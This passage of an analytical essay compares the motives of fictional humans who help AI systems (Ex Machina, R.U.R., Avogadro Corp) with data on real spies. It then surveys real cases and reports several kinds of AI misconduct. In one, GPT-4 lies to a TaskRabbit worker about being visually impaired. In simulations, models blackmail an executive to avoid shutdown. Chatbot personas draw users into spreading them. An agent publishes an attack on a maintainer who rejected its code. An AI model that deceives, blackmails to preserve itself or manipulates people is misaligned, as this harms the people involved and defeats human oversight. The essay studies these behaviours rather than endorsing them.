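The ordinary users know whom they are working for, and they want the wings. Some want them enough to accept an "expiration date", getting their wings at once and agreeing to die on a day the app sets. Simone's former boyfriend, Wiley, who runs a resistance group against the app, turns out to have made this bargain because he couldn't bear to be thought a coward. The users' strong motive is ego. A coder could classify the motive as money by treating the wings as payment in kind, but the wings bring users nothing except other people's admiration.

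The explanation of the wings is a joke about software. A programmer originally wrote the app for Buffalo Wild Wings, a restaurant chain that rejected it, and the app still tries to satisfy customers and hand out wings. Nobody designed the reward to produce obedience on this scale, whereas the recruiters who presented sabotage to European teenagers as a game did so deliberately, but also had to pay them.

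### The calm believer and the fanatic

| Helper | Strong motive | Other code | Lesser motives | Witting? | Approached or volunteer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Sect | Ideology | – | – | Yes | Volunteers |
| Goodlife | Coercion | Ideology | Ideology | Mostly | Approached, usually as captives |
| Greer | Ideology | – | – | Yes | Volunteer |
| Root | Ideology | None | None | Yes | Volunteer |
| Gabriel | Ego | Ideology | Ideology | Yes | Unclear |
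| Baltar | Ego | None | Coercion, none | Not at first | Approached |
| Users of Mrs. Davis | Ego | Money | None | Yes | Approached |

The Sect, Greer and Root all volunteered, but none of the helpers whom machines bought or threatened clearly did. In the real records, however, many of the spies who volunteered wanted money. No helper of AI so far has offered to sell a machine something, the way a sailor might telephone an embassy to sell a manual, although a machine that could move money would presumably get such offers.

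Vanity also takes a different form in real cases. Most of Herbig's spies with a strong motive in the ego category were disgruntled, and hardly any mainly wanted recognition. By contrast, Gabriel, Baltar and the users of Mrs. Davis want to be important or admired. Among the characters here, only Sabel, who is not in the sample by name, and Baltar, in his second betrayal, act as resentful employees.

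Fictional believers differ most from real ones in how they behave. Montes was calm, employed and unpaid, and the Myerses and Kadish kept up ordinary lives while they spied. Greer comes close, since he is polite, patient and apparently uninterested in money. But in the end he locks himself and Finch in a sealed room without air to stop Finch from releasing a virus against Samaritan, and suffocates while Finch escapes. Hardly anyone in the spy records set out to die for the service that ran them.

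One likely reason fiction makes AI's helpers fanatics is that an AI has no country. Herbig's spies with divided loyalties mostly served a place where people lived, often including their own relatives or friends, and they could think of themselves as helping those people. A machine gives a traitor no homeland to serve, so a writer may turn to religion, the most familiar kind of loyalty to something that is neither a person nor a nation. Stories about AI often borrow from religion openly. Forbin is a Pope, and users of Mrs. Davis earn wings. The Entity's lieutenant and the child who speaks for Samaritan in *Person of Interest* are both called Gabriel, after the angel who carries God's messages.

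Another source may be wartime collaboration. Saberhagen introduced goodlife in 1963, when many readers remembered the occupation of Europe. People who help an occupier do so openly, and some wear its uniform. This fits the Sect, whose members have nothing to hide because Colossus has already won, but not an AI that still needs secrecy, because its helpers would have to look like everyone else.

Storytelling probably matters too, though no one has tested this. Montes showed her belief mainly through the information she copied or memorised and passed on, which is dull to watch, while an audience immediately recognises a robe, a prayer or a suicide as a sign of belief.

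But real believers can also be violent, like Dylan Earl's arsonists, or conspicuous, like Abujihaad with his emails. Believers like these are useful for a single attack, but keeping access to secret reports for sixteen years requires someone who can sit through meetings without giving anything away. The spy records may make believers seem calmer than they generally are, since the excitable ones are likely to be caught early or never get a clearance. The Entity's follower in the President's bunker must have passed for a loyal official until the day he takes out a gun, which is when the audience first notices him.

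## Which fictional helpers of AI fit none of the four motives?

Five of the twenty entries in the sample seem to fall outside MICE, although two of them turn out to fit it fairly well. One of the five is Caleb Smith, the young programmer in Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina*. A security officer using MICE to screen him would find no debts, grudges, guilty secrets or strange beliefs.

### Caleb and Ava

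Scientific American's *The Inner Lives of Robots* describes Caleb as a 26-year-old coder who wins a week at a compound in Alaska with Nathan Bateman, the founder of his company. Nathan has built an android called Ava and wants Caleb to judge whether she is conscious. Ava can cause power cuts that disable Nathan's cameras, and during one of them she warns Caleb that Nathan is a liar. Caleb keeps the warning to himself. He falls for her, then learns that Nathan plans to upgrade her and wipe her memory. He gets Nathan drunk, steals his security card and reprograms the doors to open during a power cut instead of locking. Ava gets out, stabs Nathan to death and leaves Caleb trapped in the house.

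Desire, pity and the wish to rescue Ava all move Caleb to help her, and Nathan may have arranged all three. The interviewer in Reality Sandwich's *Ex Machina Are Homo Sapiens Failing the Turing Test* assumes that the company's search engine used Caleb's pornography searches to generate Ava's face. Caleb feels pity when he finds footage of earlier androids whom Nathan held captive. His wish to rescue Ava depends on Nathan being a brute. In *Ex machina alex garland interview sxsw 2015*, Garland wonders how much of Nathan's behavior is an act, meant to make him "something that Caleb feels he must rescue this apparently female robot from".

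Nathan also does the spotting and assessing that an intelligence service would do. He chose Caleb, a decent young man with no family or girlfriend, for his emotional profile, and he says the real test was whether Ava could get such a man to help her escape. Scraps from the Loft's *Ex Machina (2014)* calls Caleb "the rat in the maze", but Nathan uses that image for Ava, and Caleb is the way out he gave her.

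Nobody pays or threatens Caleb. Ideology is the most plausible of the four motives, because wiping Ava's memory might amount to killing a person. In Scene Creek's *Alex Garland Talks Allegiances and A.I. in Ex Machina*, Garland says, "All I can say is I'm with Ava". But Caleb makes no plan to rescue Kyoko, Nathan's silent companion, even though she has shown him that she is an android too. Someone acting on principle would have worried about her as well.

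RASCLS describes Ava's method well. Burkett advises officers to become one of the few people, perhaps the only one, who understands the recruit. Ava reverses this by making Caleb think he is the only person who understands her. The coming upgrade creates scarcity. Caleb makes a small commitment when he keeps quiet about her first warning, like a recruit who hands over the office telephone directory. Burkett also describes a free-rider problem, in which a potential recruit hopes that other people will take the risk. Caleb can't count on others, because nobody else is coming to help Ava.

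All this explains how Ava wins Caleb over. The database's "ingratiation" comes closer to explaining why he agrees, since he hopes she will love him. He resembles Donald Keyser, the American official who thought he was helping his lover. But "attachment" is a better word, because "ingratiation" suggests currying favour and Caleb also wants to save Ava for her own sake.

### Cameron Walker's creatures

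In "Plaything", a 2025 episode of *Black Mirror*, Cameron Walker becomes attached to the creatures in a video game, without any flirtation. He reviews games for a British magazine in the 1990s. A programmer shows him a game full of small creatures called Thronglets and tells him they are sentient, and Cameron steals a copy. While on LSD, he finds he can understand their language, and he buys computer equipment that he believes they have asked for.

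While Cameron is out, a drug dealer who often sleeps at his flat tortures and kills many of the creatures. Cameron strangles him, hides the body and spends about forty years scavenging hardware for the survivors. He also fits a port into his own skull so that they can live inside him. After the police arrest him in 2034, he asks for pen and paper and draws a symbol for the security camera to read. The symbol is code that lets the creatures take over the government's central server. They send a signal through the emergency broadcast system, and people across the city collapse.

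Cameron started helping because some small creatures seemed to need him, and the coding rules go by why a helper started. A coder who saw only the police station scenes would choose ideology, because by then Cameron believes the creatures will merge with human beings and end conflict. Charlie Brooker, who wrote the episode, was inspired by his own devotion to a Tamagotchi, a toy pet that its owner has to keep feeding.

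Ingratiation fits the period after the killing, when Cameron tries to convince the creatures that he means well. It fits the beginning less well, because at that point he is much more powerful than they are and behaves more like a parent than someone seeking favor.

Commitment best explains Cameron's next forty years. Burkett argues that people who have sacrificed a great deal for a belief will go to great lengths to keep it, and uses this to explain why Penkovsky went on spying when the Soviet authorities were closing in on him. Cameron has killed a man for the Thronglets, so if he decided they were only a game, he would have to accept that he had killed for nothing.

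### Helena and the robots

In Čapek's *R.U.R.*, translated by David Wyllie, Helena Glory pities robots as a class before she has properly met one. The robots are artificial people of flesh and blood, and she comes to the island factory that makes them for the whole world. She represents the League of Humanity, which has more than two thousand members and wants to free the robots and pay them wages. She mistakes the factory's managers for robots, calls them "brothers" and makes her speech to them. Then she marries the managing director, Domin, and stays.

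Ten years later the robots revolt and surround the house. Dr Gall, who runs the research department, confesses that he has been secretly altering some of them for three years. He says they became aware of their own strength and now hate mankind. Helena says Gall is not to blame, because she had begged him for years to give the robots a soul. She felt sorry for them, but she was also afraid of them. She thought they couldn't hate people so much if they were more like people, but Domin replies that people hate each other more than anything else could.

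Ideology is the better code for Helena's motive, though a second coder could choose "none". She had a belief about how the world ought to be, belonged to an organisation that promoted it, and kept pressing for it after her marriage. Seton Hill University's *RUR* introduces her as idealistic. On the other hand, someone with Herbig's "divided loyalties" would prefer robots to people, and Helena never does. Her old nurse, Nana, even says that Helena hates robots and won't let one touch her. But Ben-Ami Kadish, the engineer who spied for Israel, also thought he was helping one side without harming the other, and the database still counts people like him as spies with divided loyalties.

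The choice also depends on which English version the coder reads. The 1923 version of Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, based on Paul Selver's translation, leaves out the line in which Helena says she felt sorry for the robots. She says only that if robots were more human, they would understand people better and couldn't hate them. This makes her less of a campaigner and more like someone trying to make a dangerous machine safe, which would favour coding her motive as "none".

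RASCLS doesn't explain why Helena helps the robots, because no robot tries to influence her. The robot Radius tells her he wants to be the master of people, and she still writes a note to save him from being scrapped. Later, when he is leading the siege, she begs one of the managers not to shoot him. Radius never thanks her or promises her anything. She has no handler, and the spy records include volunteers who also started without one, such as Abujihaad, but he had someone to write to.

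Gall, who is not in the sample, is the clearest example of ingratiation in these stories. Helena says she knew he couldn't refuse her, and Domin says Gall loves her. Gall says he was conducting his own experiment, which would make his motive ego, but he may be protecting her. If he was trying to please anyone, it was Helena, who is human.

It is also uncertain how much harm the two of them did. Busman, the commercial director, points out that Gall altered only a few hundred robots, about one in a million, and blames the revolt on the number the company had sold. Helena's other secret act mattered more to the people in the house. Women had stopped having children, so she burned both copies of the formula for making robots, hoping to end production. The managers had planned to trade the formula for their lives, but had kept this from her for her own good.

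### Employees who are only doing their jobs

In William Hertling's *Avogadro Corp*, almost everyone who helps the AI does so without knowing it. David Ryan leads a project at a large internet company to build ELOPe, a program that rewords emails to make recipients more likely to agree. When a vice-president threatens to remove it from the company's servers because it uses too much computing power, Ryan secretly instructs it to win support for the project. ELOPe soon starts sending messages in other people's names. Managers approve new servers, contractors change its code, and one of Ryan's closest colleagues leaves town because of a false message about an illness in his family.

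The employees' motives depend on how one describes what they did. A technician who installed servers because a manager asked for them was doing the job. If the same act is described as strengthening a program that nobody controls, the technician had no motive for it, because the technician never decided to do that. The rule for unwitting helpers uses the first description, so the motive is ordinary work, which isn't one of the four.

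Money doesn't seem to be the employees' motive, since they would have drawn the same salaries if the email had never come. The Europeans who burned warehouses for a few hundred euros, by contrast, were paid for that particular task, and most would presumably have refused to do it for nothing.

A real false flag operation hides much less from the recruit. Bergersen, the Pentagon analyst, was wrong about which government he was helping, but he knew he could go to jail, so he needed a motive strong enough to overcome that fear. Avogadro's employees have no such fear, because ELOPe hides the whole operation from them. This also gives ELOPe less of a hold on them. If Bergersen had discovered the truth, he would already have committed a crime and might have felt unable to go to the police. An employee who discovers the truth about ELOPe has done nothing wrong and can report it.

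Here RASCLS is far more useful than MICE, and the main principle is authority. Burkett says that most CIA cover stories are designed to make an officer seem authoritative, and that officers dress for the part and use props. ELOPe needs only a manager's name at the top of a message. It has also learned from a vast number of emails which wording gets a particular person to agree, so it comes close to automating Cialdini's six principles.

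Ryan is the only person whose motive MICE describes. He wants to save his project and his standing in the company, which would be coded as ego, but he thinks the program is working for him.

Gene Keyes, an auditor who prefers paper to computers, helps to uncover the scheme by noticing odd patterns in the company's spending. Watching the staff for signs of guilt or sudden wealth would have been useless.

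### The Greys

In *The Sarah Connor Chronicles*, the AI Skynet has destroyed most of humanity in a nuclear war, and the human resistance calls people who work for its machines "Greys". The best-known Grey is Charles Fischer, who appears in the 2008 episode "Complications" and has taught the machines about human behaviour. The machines send him back to before the war, as both a mission and a reward.

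Survival is the Greys' most obvious motive, and coercion is the closest of the four. But Herbig's coerced spies each faced a particular threat, such as harm to a relative, whereas a Grey may only have seen that the machines were winning. The Greys were not all helpless, either, since other people in the same ruins joined the resistance. The series shows too little of how the machines recruited the Greys to settle the question. Coercion is the more reasonable code because the danger comes from the side they work for, but "none" is possible. Money is a secondary motive for Fischer, because his return to a world with electricity and food counts as payment in kind.

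Burkett describes the same calculation favoring the resistance in occupied Europe. As the war turned against Germany and its allies, people came under growing pressure to prove that they had taken some part in the resistance and had not collaborated. OSS recruiters hinted at their power, which Skynet would hardly need to do. Authority and social proof therefore describe the Greys' position quite well, though neither explains why one survivor joins the machines and another fights them.

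Čapek had imagined a very different helper under the same conditions. The robots in *R.U.R.* spare only the builder Alquist, because he works with his hands. They cannot make more robots without the formula that Helena burned, so they order him to rediscover it. In the 1923 version, Radius offers him "the endless possessions of the earth" and threatens him with death. Alquist tells them to kill him. He had been trying to find the formula anyway, because if no human beings are left he wants there to be robots, "at least the shadow of man". Neither the bribe nor the threat sways him, and he works out of something like belief.

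### Is a fifth category needed?

| Helper | Strong motive | Other code | Lesser motives | Witting? | Approached or volunteer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caleb | None (attachment) | Ego | – | Yes | Approached |
| Cameron Walker | None (attachment) | Ideology | Ideology | Yes | Unclear |
| Helena | Ideology | None | None | No handler | Volunteer |
| The employees | None (ordinary work) | Money | – | No | Approached |
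| The Greys | Coercion | None | Money | Yes | Unclear |

Helena and the Greys fit MICE if we broaden two of its motives slightly. Ideology has to include a belief that its holder thinks will benefit both sides, and coercion has to include fear of a conqueror who has not threatened anyone in particular. Broadening coercion makes fiction harder to compare with the American records, because no foreign power occupied the United States between 1947 and 2015.

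Counting Avogadro's employees as helping for money would be a mistake. It would make everyone with a salary a paid helper, and raise the number of fictional helpers who act for money from three to four. Their ignorance isn't a motive either. It belongs in the column that records whether a helper is witting, because it means the machine has to keep them deceived but doesn't have to offer them anything.

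Attachment deserves a category of its own. Charney and Irvin would put it under ego, as would a coder who saw Caleb as a lonely man flattered by a beautiful woman. That would raise the number of fictional helpers with ego as their strong motive from five to seven, though neither of the two additions is particularly vain. It would also mislead anyone trying to protect a secret. Vain and resentful employees tend to boast or complain, so colleagues may notice them. Caleb seems a pleasant, conscientious employee, and his conscience is part of what makes him useful to Ava. Burkett's complaint that MICE directs officers towards weaknesses applies here, since a checklist of faults will miss someone who can be recruited through their kindness.

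The records of real spies also support a separate category for ingratiation. Among the spies Herbig studied, ingratiation was the strong motive almost four times as often as coercion, which is one of the four motives.

RASCLS can't replace a fifth category. Liking works on Caleb, authority on the employees and commitment on Cameron, but these principles describe what a handler does, and Helena has no handler. They would also apply to nearly everyone else in the sample, so they would not distinguish the helpers from one another.

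Adding attachment as a fifth motive creates a problem, because most recruits like their handlers at least a little. Bergersen and Popov were both fond of theirs, but they also took money. One test is whether the person would have done the same for a stranger who made the same offer. By that test, Caleb acts from attachment, since he ignores Kyoko, who needs rescuing just as much. Root, in *Person of Interest*, does not, because she set out to free the Machine before it had spoken to her.

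Even with this test, the coding rules probably undercount attachment, because they record why people began, and fondness for a handler usually takes many meetings to grow. The recruit who felt he was spying for Polymeropoulos personally might have started for any of the four reasons.

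## Why do people already act on behalf of AI systems?

Some real people already run errands for AI agents and speak for chatbots in public, though on a much smaller scale than Caleb or Cameron Walker. Few are helpers in the sense used for the fictional cases, because a person or a company usually controls the AI. In each real case, it therefore matters who controlled the AI as well as why the person acted.

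### Errands for pay

The best-known early case was a test. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit checking the model for dangerous abilities, had it try to get past a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out software. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. OpenAI described the exchange in the safety report it published with the model. Researchers had set the task and used the website on GPT-4's behalf, and the worker was doing a paid job for what seemed to be a person.

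By 2026 an AI agent could hire people without a researcher's help. On 1 February, Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a marketplace where agents pay people for physical tasks. Becher (2026) describes the process in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'*. A developer connects an agent to the site, and the agent searches a directory of people by location and hourly rate. It can message someone directly or post a "bounty", a task with a price, and choose among the applicants. The worker sends proof, usually a photograph, and the site then releases the payment it has held.

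Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, tried to earn money there soon after the launch. According to The Decoder's summary, *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, no agent contacted him, although he charged only five dollars an hour. He then applied for tasks. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic on behalf of an AI start-up, and when he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. Another task paid 50 cents for each flyer he put up, but the flyers weren't ready when he arrived. He earned nothing in two days, and every task was advertising for an AI start-up.

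In a more elaborate stunt in March, an agent named Lobsty Klawfman hired Karim Alejandro Vazquez Alvarez, a Mexican content creator, to release a lobster into the sea for $270, according to *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human Feel Like a Groveling Publicity Stunt?* (Wilkins, 2026). The agent scolded him online for sending photographs instead of video. Its anonymous operators said that the idea and nearly all the decisions were the agent's own, but it couldn't see the pictures, so they told it what was in them. Alvarez complained that he had worked for two days without pay, but the operators said they had sent the money.

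In both stories the AI was working for people, and this may be typical. In JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a lawyer who signed up to see the site as a worker does writes that an agent there is usually working for a company or a developer, though this is an informed impression rather than a count.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined how each of the 303 bounties publicly visible on 20 February had reached the site. People using the website posted 204. The other 99 came through channels meant for software, from only 28 accounts. One of these accounts posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds. Another set of listings included instructions to send results to an address that works only on the poster's own computer, a mistake that a program is more likely to make than a person.

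These signs show that software posted the tasks, but not that the software decided what to ask for. In a few listings, the agents seem to have acted more independently. An agent called Clawdia wanted an item delivered to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another, called Bubo Dangerson, offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and explained, "I need a body." Thirty-one people applied. Mehta and Deshkumar call such listings suggestive but concede that a person may have been directing the agent. Workers can't tell either, because the site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including every one that had used a software channel.

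*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) provides a second count, from 31 May. Two people independently coded 981 listings on the site, and a third settled disagreements. Of the 779 listings that were real tasks, 676 were labelled "human" and 72 were labelled "agent" or "bot". Those 72 came from only 20 displayed names. The label doesn't establish who controlled a task, and it measures something different from the channels in the February study, so the two studies can't show whether agents were leaving the site.

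The platform's own numbers suggest a much bigger market than the listings do.

| 2026 | Sign-ups or profiles | Work on offer | Evidence of completed work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 February | 130, then about 146,000 | – | – | Becher |
| 20 February | 539,000 | 303 listings with 12,049 places | 37 marked complete, 35 of them with no place filled | Mehta and Deshkumar |
| 11 March | Over 590,000 | 11,300 "active bounties" | Over 5,500 jobs, according to Tani | Becher |
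| Late March | Over 660,000 | – | – | Wilkins |
| 31 May | – | 981 listings, 531 already cancelled | Not studied | YeckehZaare |
| July | Over 776,000 | – | – | JURIST |
| December | Over 787,000 | – | No count given | RentAHuman's home page |

The large figures for available work probably count places for workers rather than tasks. In February the home page advertised 12,049 "total bounties", exactly the number of places in the 303 listings that Mehta and Deshkumar collected. A single request for 500 people to follow a social media account therefore counts 500 times. The "more than 11,000 job ads" that Semafor reported that month, citing WIRED, were probably a few hundred.

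Nobody outside the company has confirmed the 5,500 completed jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar give two inconsistent rates for places filled, 0.8% and about 2%, both very low. But their sample covers only two weeks of public listings, so it can't disprove Tani's figure. YeckehZaare checked two rival sites in May and found one listing in total.

Sign-ups are a poor measure of willingness to work for a machine. The lawyer in JURIST signed up from Iran, mostly out of curiosity, and learned during registration that he could not take bounties in his country. Rogers signed up to write an article. The total number of sign-ups grew by about 145,000 in a single day in the first week, but by only about 11,000 between July and December.

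The people who do apply seem mainly to want money, even in small amounts. The median price in February was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the tasks paid less than $10. Some people applied for tasks that looked dishonest, including 87 for a listing to create Google accounts in bulk and 79 for one that sought help with the one-time codes that protect accounts. The applicants resemble the disposable recruits in Europe, who also accepted small sums from strangers online. But applying is free, and it doesn't show that the person would have carried out the task.

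For some people, attention is a secondary motive. One of the site's most widely shared jobs was to stand in public with a sign saying that an AI had paid for it, and Alvarez, who makes his living from his online audience, posted each stage of the lobster's journey. Few workers can be acting out of loyalty to AI, since most can't know whether an AI hired them.

Workers may also give a stranger some power over them. YeckehZaare found that requesters asked for proof of identity in 241 of the 779 tasks and required the worker to use or verify a personal account in 190. A handler values a spy's signed receipt partly because it can later be used as a threat. The study covers only what listings request, so it doesn't show whether any requester has used such material to threaten a worker.

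The most useful customers so far are probably businesses. On the founders' page at the start-up investor Y Combinator, *RentAHuman* describes collecting data for robotics companies and an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat. Semafor reports that an agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and chose to pay someone to deliver more for the organisers. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, cautions against generalising from the measurements until others repeat them on more platforms and over a longer time.

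### Belief and attachment

People have worked much harder for chatbots that paid them nothing. Adele Lopez investigated these people in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, published on the web forum LessWrong in September 2025. She read through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts. She had started with reports of psychosis among chatbot users and concluded that these were a small part of something larger.

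From April 2025, the accounts' owners reported that they had "awakened" their AI, nearly always ChatGPT running GPT-4o, a model released a year earlier. Many of the accounts had been dormant or devoted to other interests. The owners typically introduced the awakened character on several forums with a manifesto that the AI had written about its own consciousness. Spirals were a constant theme, so Lopez calls the characters Spiral Personas. She thinks an update on 27 March is a more likely cause of the surge in these reports than the overly flattering version that OpenAI released on 28 April, which many people blamed, because the surge had begun weeks before that version. OpenAI also gave ChatGPT a memory of past conversations on 10 April, but she thinks this came slightly too late to explain the surge.

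The users then began posting publicly on the persona's behalf. CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a summary of the findings, describes posts that user and AI both signed, though the AI had apparently written most of the text. Users also replied to one another by pasting in their chatbots' words, so that the two AIs could talk. "We are being used as copy and paste bots," one of them wrote. In about 30% of cases the persona began to direct a project. Some users spread "seeds", prompts meant to produce the same kind of persona in other people's chatbots, or "spores", texts meant to recreate one particular persona elsewhere.

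These users come closer to the helpers in fiction than anyone on RentAHuman, because nobody is known to have directed the personas. But the chatbot wasn't necessarily in charge. Several readers replied to Lopez that the impetus came from the users, and that the chatbot amplified their half-formed ideas and repeated them back. When Lopez tried a few of the seed prompts herself, about half produced the same kind of persona, even on a newer model. OpenAI could also change or withdraw the model at any time.

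Lopez called many of these relationships parasitic, mainly because the AI reinforced false beliefs. One reader objected that this left out what the users thought they were doing. If a persona claims to be a sentient being in danger, people who help it may see themselves as giving "humanitarian aid", which would be misguided altruism. Their motive would then be ideology. The reader offered this as a plausible guess, not as something users had reported.

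Lopez agreed in part. Most of the users took the ideas at least somewhat seriously and felt hopeful about a new era they had joined early. But she thought altruism wasn't their only motive, because the AIs had also encouraged "inflated self-importance" in them. In MICE terms, that adds ego to ideology. Many also described the relationship as a friendship or a romance, which points to attachment. Lopez worked from public posts and avoided analysing individuals, so her evidence can't show which of the three motives was strongest.

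Illness, rather than a motive, may explain why a few people acted. One former user said that from April to late June 2025 he was in a state like intoxication, with grandiose delusions, little appetite and mystical thinking. He thought it was a new kind of trance, but another reader told him that he was describing textbook mania. Others rejected the idea that illness or manipulation explained everything, and argued that adults may choose to campaign for AI rights.

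Lopez's record is incomplete because she found people who chose to post, and people who feel uneasy about such a relationship have less reason to. She recorded 115 cases and guessed that the true number was between about 2,000 and the tens of thousands. When she revisited the accounts in December 2025, only about half were still active. A moderator of a Reddit forum about controlling AI reported that such submissions had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier level.

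The press quickly saw this as a religion. Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising* describes groups on Reddit and Discord that share a vocabulary of "resonance", "lattice" and "recursion". These groups sound like the devotees of Colossus, but the accounts Lopez describes mostly show people posting text.

Raymond Douglas's *Persona Parasitology* (2026) examines what we should expect if AI personas behave like parasites. Douglas separates what a persona says it wants from what makes it spread. A persona may sincerely favour peaceful coexistence and still belong to a pattern that spreads by exploiting people, because the versions that get users to post are the ones that get copied. On this view, a persona's good intentions are no reason to trust it, and an AI can gain helpers without planning to.

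Douglas also proposes a test. If selection of this kind were strong, the personas should diversify, so finding the same style and audience in late 2026 would count against the theory. Critics point out that companies train models and choose which to keep, and that the phenomenon faded around the time OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. That decline is also some evidence against the theory, because a character that could move from model to model should have survived the withdrawal better.

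The same model was the subject of a larger and more ordinary campaign. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Users protested under the slogan "keep4o", and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. Some campaigners said they had lost a friend or companion, while others preferred the way it wrote. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, a forum post written with AI help, also says that users sent OpenAI employees death threats in the model's own words, but it is a weak source for such a serious claim.

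The campaigners wanted the AI product back, which is also what an AI bent on its own survival would want, and for a while they got it. But they were mostly acting for themselves, as customers, and they asked its maker openly. Attachment would explain why some of them missed a companion, but no theory of recruitment is needed to explain why others missed a writing style.

Far more people think AI might deserve moral concern than have acted on the idea. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey in which one in five American adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient. Thirty-eight percent supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 71% agreed that it would deserve respect. But 69% also supported banning its creation, so concern for sentient AI doesn't imply wanting it to exist. In *Subjective Experience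 in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), 838 Americans gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2034.

Most of the questions in these surveys are about an AI that might exist one day, and respondents can support its rights without giving anything up. Irvin's point about spies applies here too, since a motive that millions of people share can't explain why a few thousand act. Lopez's cases suggest that the people who act usually differ from the rest in having spent months talking privately with one particular character.

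### Threats

The evidence on coercion comes from simulations. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave AI models control of the email account of a fictional company. From the messages, a model could learn that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Many models wrote to the executive and threatened to reveal the affair. The researchers had deliberately left them few other ways to prevent the shutdown.

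The researchers tested 16 models from several companies. In the main version of the test, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to endanger people or use personal information as leverage reduced its rate to 37%.

It is unclear how far these rates apply to real offices. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in 55% of the runs where it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those where it stated that it was in a test. Anthropic reports that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, no longer blackmail anyone in this scenario. Better training may explain this, but newer models are also better at recognising an artificial test, and this one has been public since June 2025.

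The experiment also ended at the threat. The executive was fictional, so nobody had to decide whether to give in, report the message or switch the machine off. The experiment is evidence that some models would try the method the KGB's Levchenko called "goofy", but it did not test whether that method would work on people.

When Anthropic published the study, it knew of no such behaviour by a model in actual use. A milder real case followed in February 2026. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used graph-drawing software matplotlib, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent published an article attacking his character and accusing him of prejudice against AI. Its anonymous operator later said they had not reviewed the article before it appeared. Shambaugh still didn't accept the code. The agent had no secret to use against him and could only attack his reputation,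 which he defended by publicising the attack himself.

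## Which motives does fiction exaggerate or neglect, and why?

The people who run errands for AI agents mostly want money, and so did about half of the 209 American spies. Among the twenty fictional helpers, money is the strong motive for only three. The table compares the helpers with the spies, using Herbig's figures for the spies. The third column shows the results if all fourteen doubtful fictional entries are switched to their other code. The last two columns include lesser motives, so their percentages total more than 100. The bottom row covers attachment and ordinary work among the helpers, and ingratiation among the spies.

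| Motive | Helpers, strong motive | Helpers, doubtful entries switched | Spies, strong motive | Helpers, any strength | Spies, any strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 3 (15%) | 2 (10%) | 49% | 6 (30%) | 65% |
| Ideology | 4 (20%) | 5 (25%) | 25% | 7 (35%) | 31% |
| Coercion | 5 (25%) | 4 (20%) | 2% | 8 (40%) | 5% |
| Ego | 5 (25%) | 4 (20%) | 15% | 7 (35%) | 28–53% |
| None of the four | 3 (15%) | 5 (25%) | 9% | 9 (45%) | 19% |

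### What twenty cases can bear

Percentages from small samples are uncertain, and the Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate that uncertainty. If five of twenty helpers were coerced, the 95% interval for the true share runs from 11% to 47%, still far above the spies' 2%. For money it runs from 5% to 36%, well below the spies' 49%. The intervals for ideology and ego both contain the American figures, so twenty cases don't show a difference in those motives.

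The formula assumes a random sample, but these twenty entries are hand-picked, so the real uncertainty is larger. It also treats the entries as independent, although three come from *Daemon*. This overlap matters little, because coercion stays at 25% and money at 15% when each of the sixteen works gets one vote, split among its helpers.

Both gaps also remain after the doubtful entries are switched. Money ranks first among the spies and last or joint last among the helpers in either coding. Coercion is the rarest motive among the spies, but among the helpers it ranks joint first before the switch and joint third after it.

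A harsher test switches only the entries that would bring fiction closer to reality. The number of helpers motivated by money then rises to five of twenty, and fewer than 3% of random samples of twenty real spies would include five or fewer who spied mainly for money. The number coerced falls to two, Jerry and Rachel, and about 7% of random samples would include at least two coerced spies. The finding that fiction neglects money is therefore firmer than the finding that it exaggerates coercion.

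Occupation probably explains part of the gap, because among the spies with a single motive in the 2002 study, civilians named money far less often than servicemen did. But three-quarters of the Americans who began spying after 1990 were civilians, and money was still the strong motive for 37% of them. In Europe, according to the unofficial summary by Breached.company, only 16% of the 70 convicted spies were in military service, yet most of the 70 took money.

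The European studies don't give a share for each strong motive, so the table has no column for them. They agree with the American data on money, which was also the dominant motive in the ICCT's sabotage cases. Coercion played a minor part in the Swedish cases, though the study found no handler who used drink or drug problems for blackmail, according to Nordic Defence Sector. American spies resemble European ones in other ways too. *Espionage by Europeans* (Jonsson, 2024) found that people convicted in Europe between 2010 and 2021 were also overwhelmingly male and middle-aged, and mostly worked outside defence and intelligence.

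### Volunteers, friends and the unwitting

Four of the twenty helpers volunteered, all of them believers: the Sect, Greer, Root and Helena. The AI or its servants approached twelve others, and in the remaining four cases the story leaves it unclear who approached whom. Among the American spies, 120 of the 207 whose cases are clear (58%) volunteered. Fiction seems to neglect volunteers, but if the helpers in all four unclear cases volunteered, the share would rise to 40%, and twenty helpers are too few to distinguish that from 58%.

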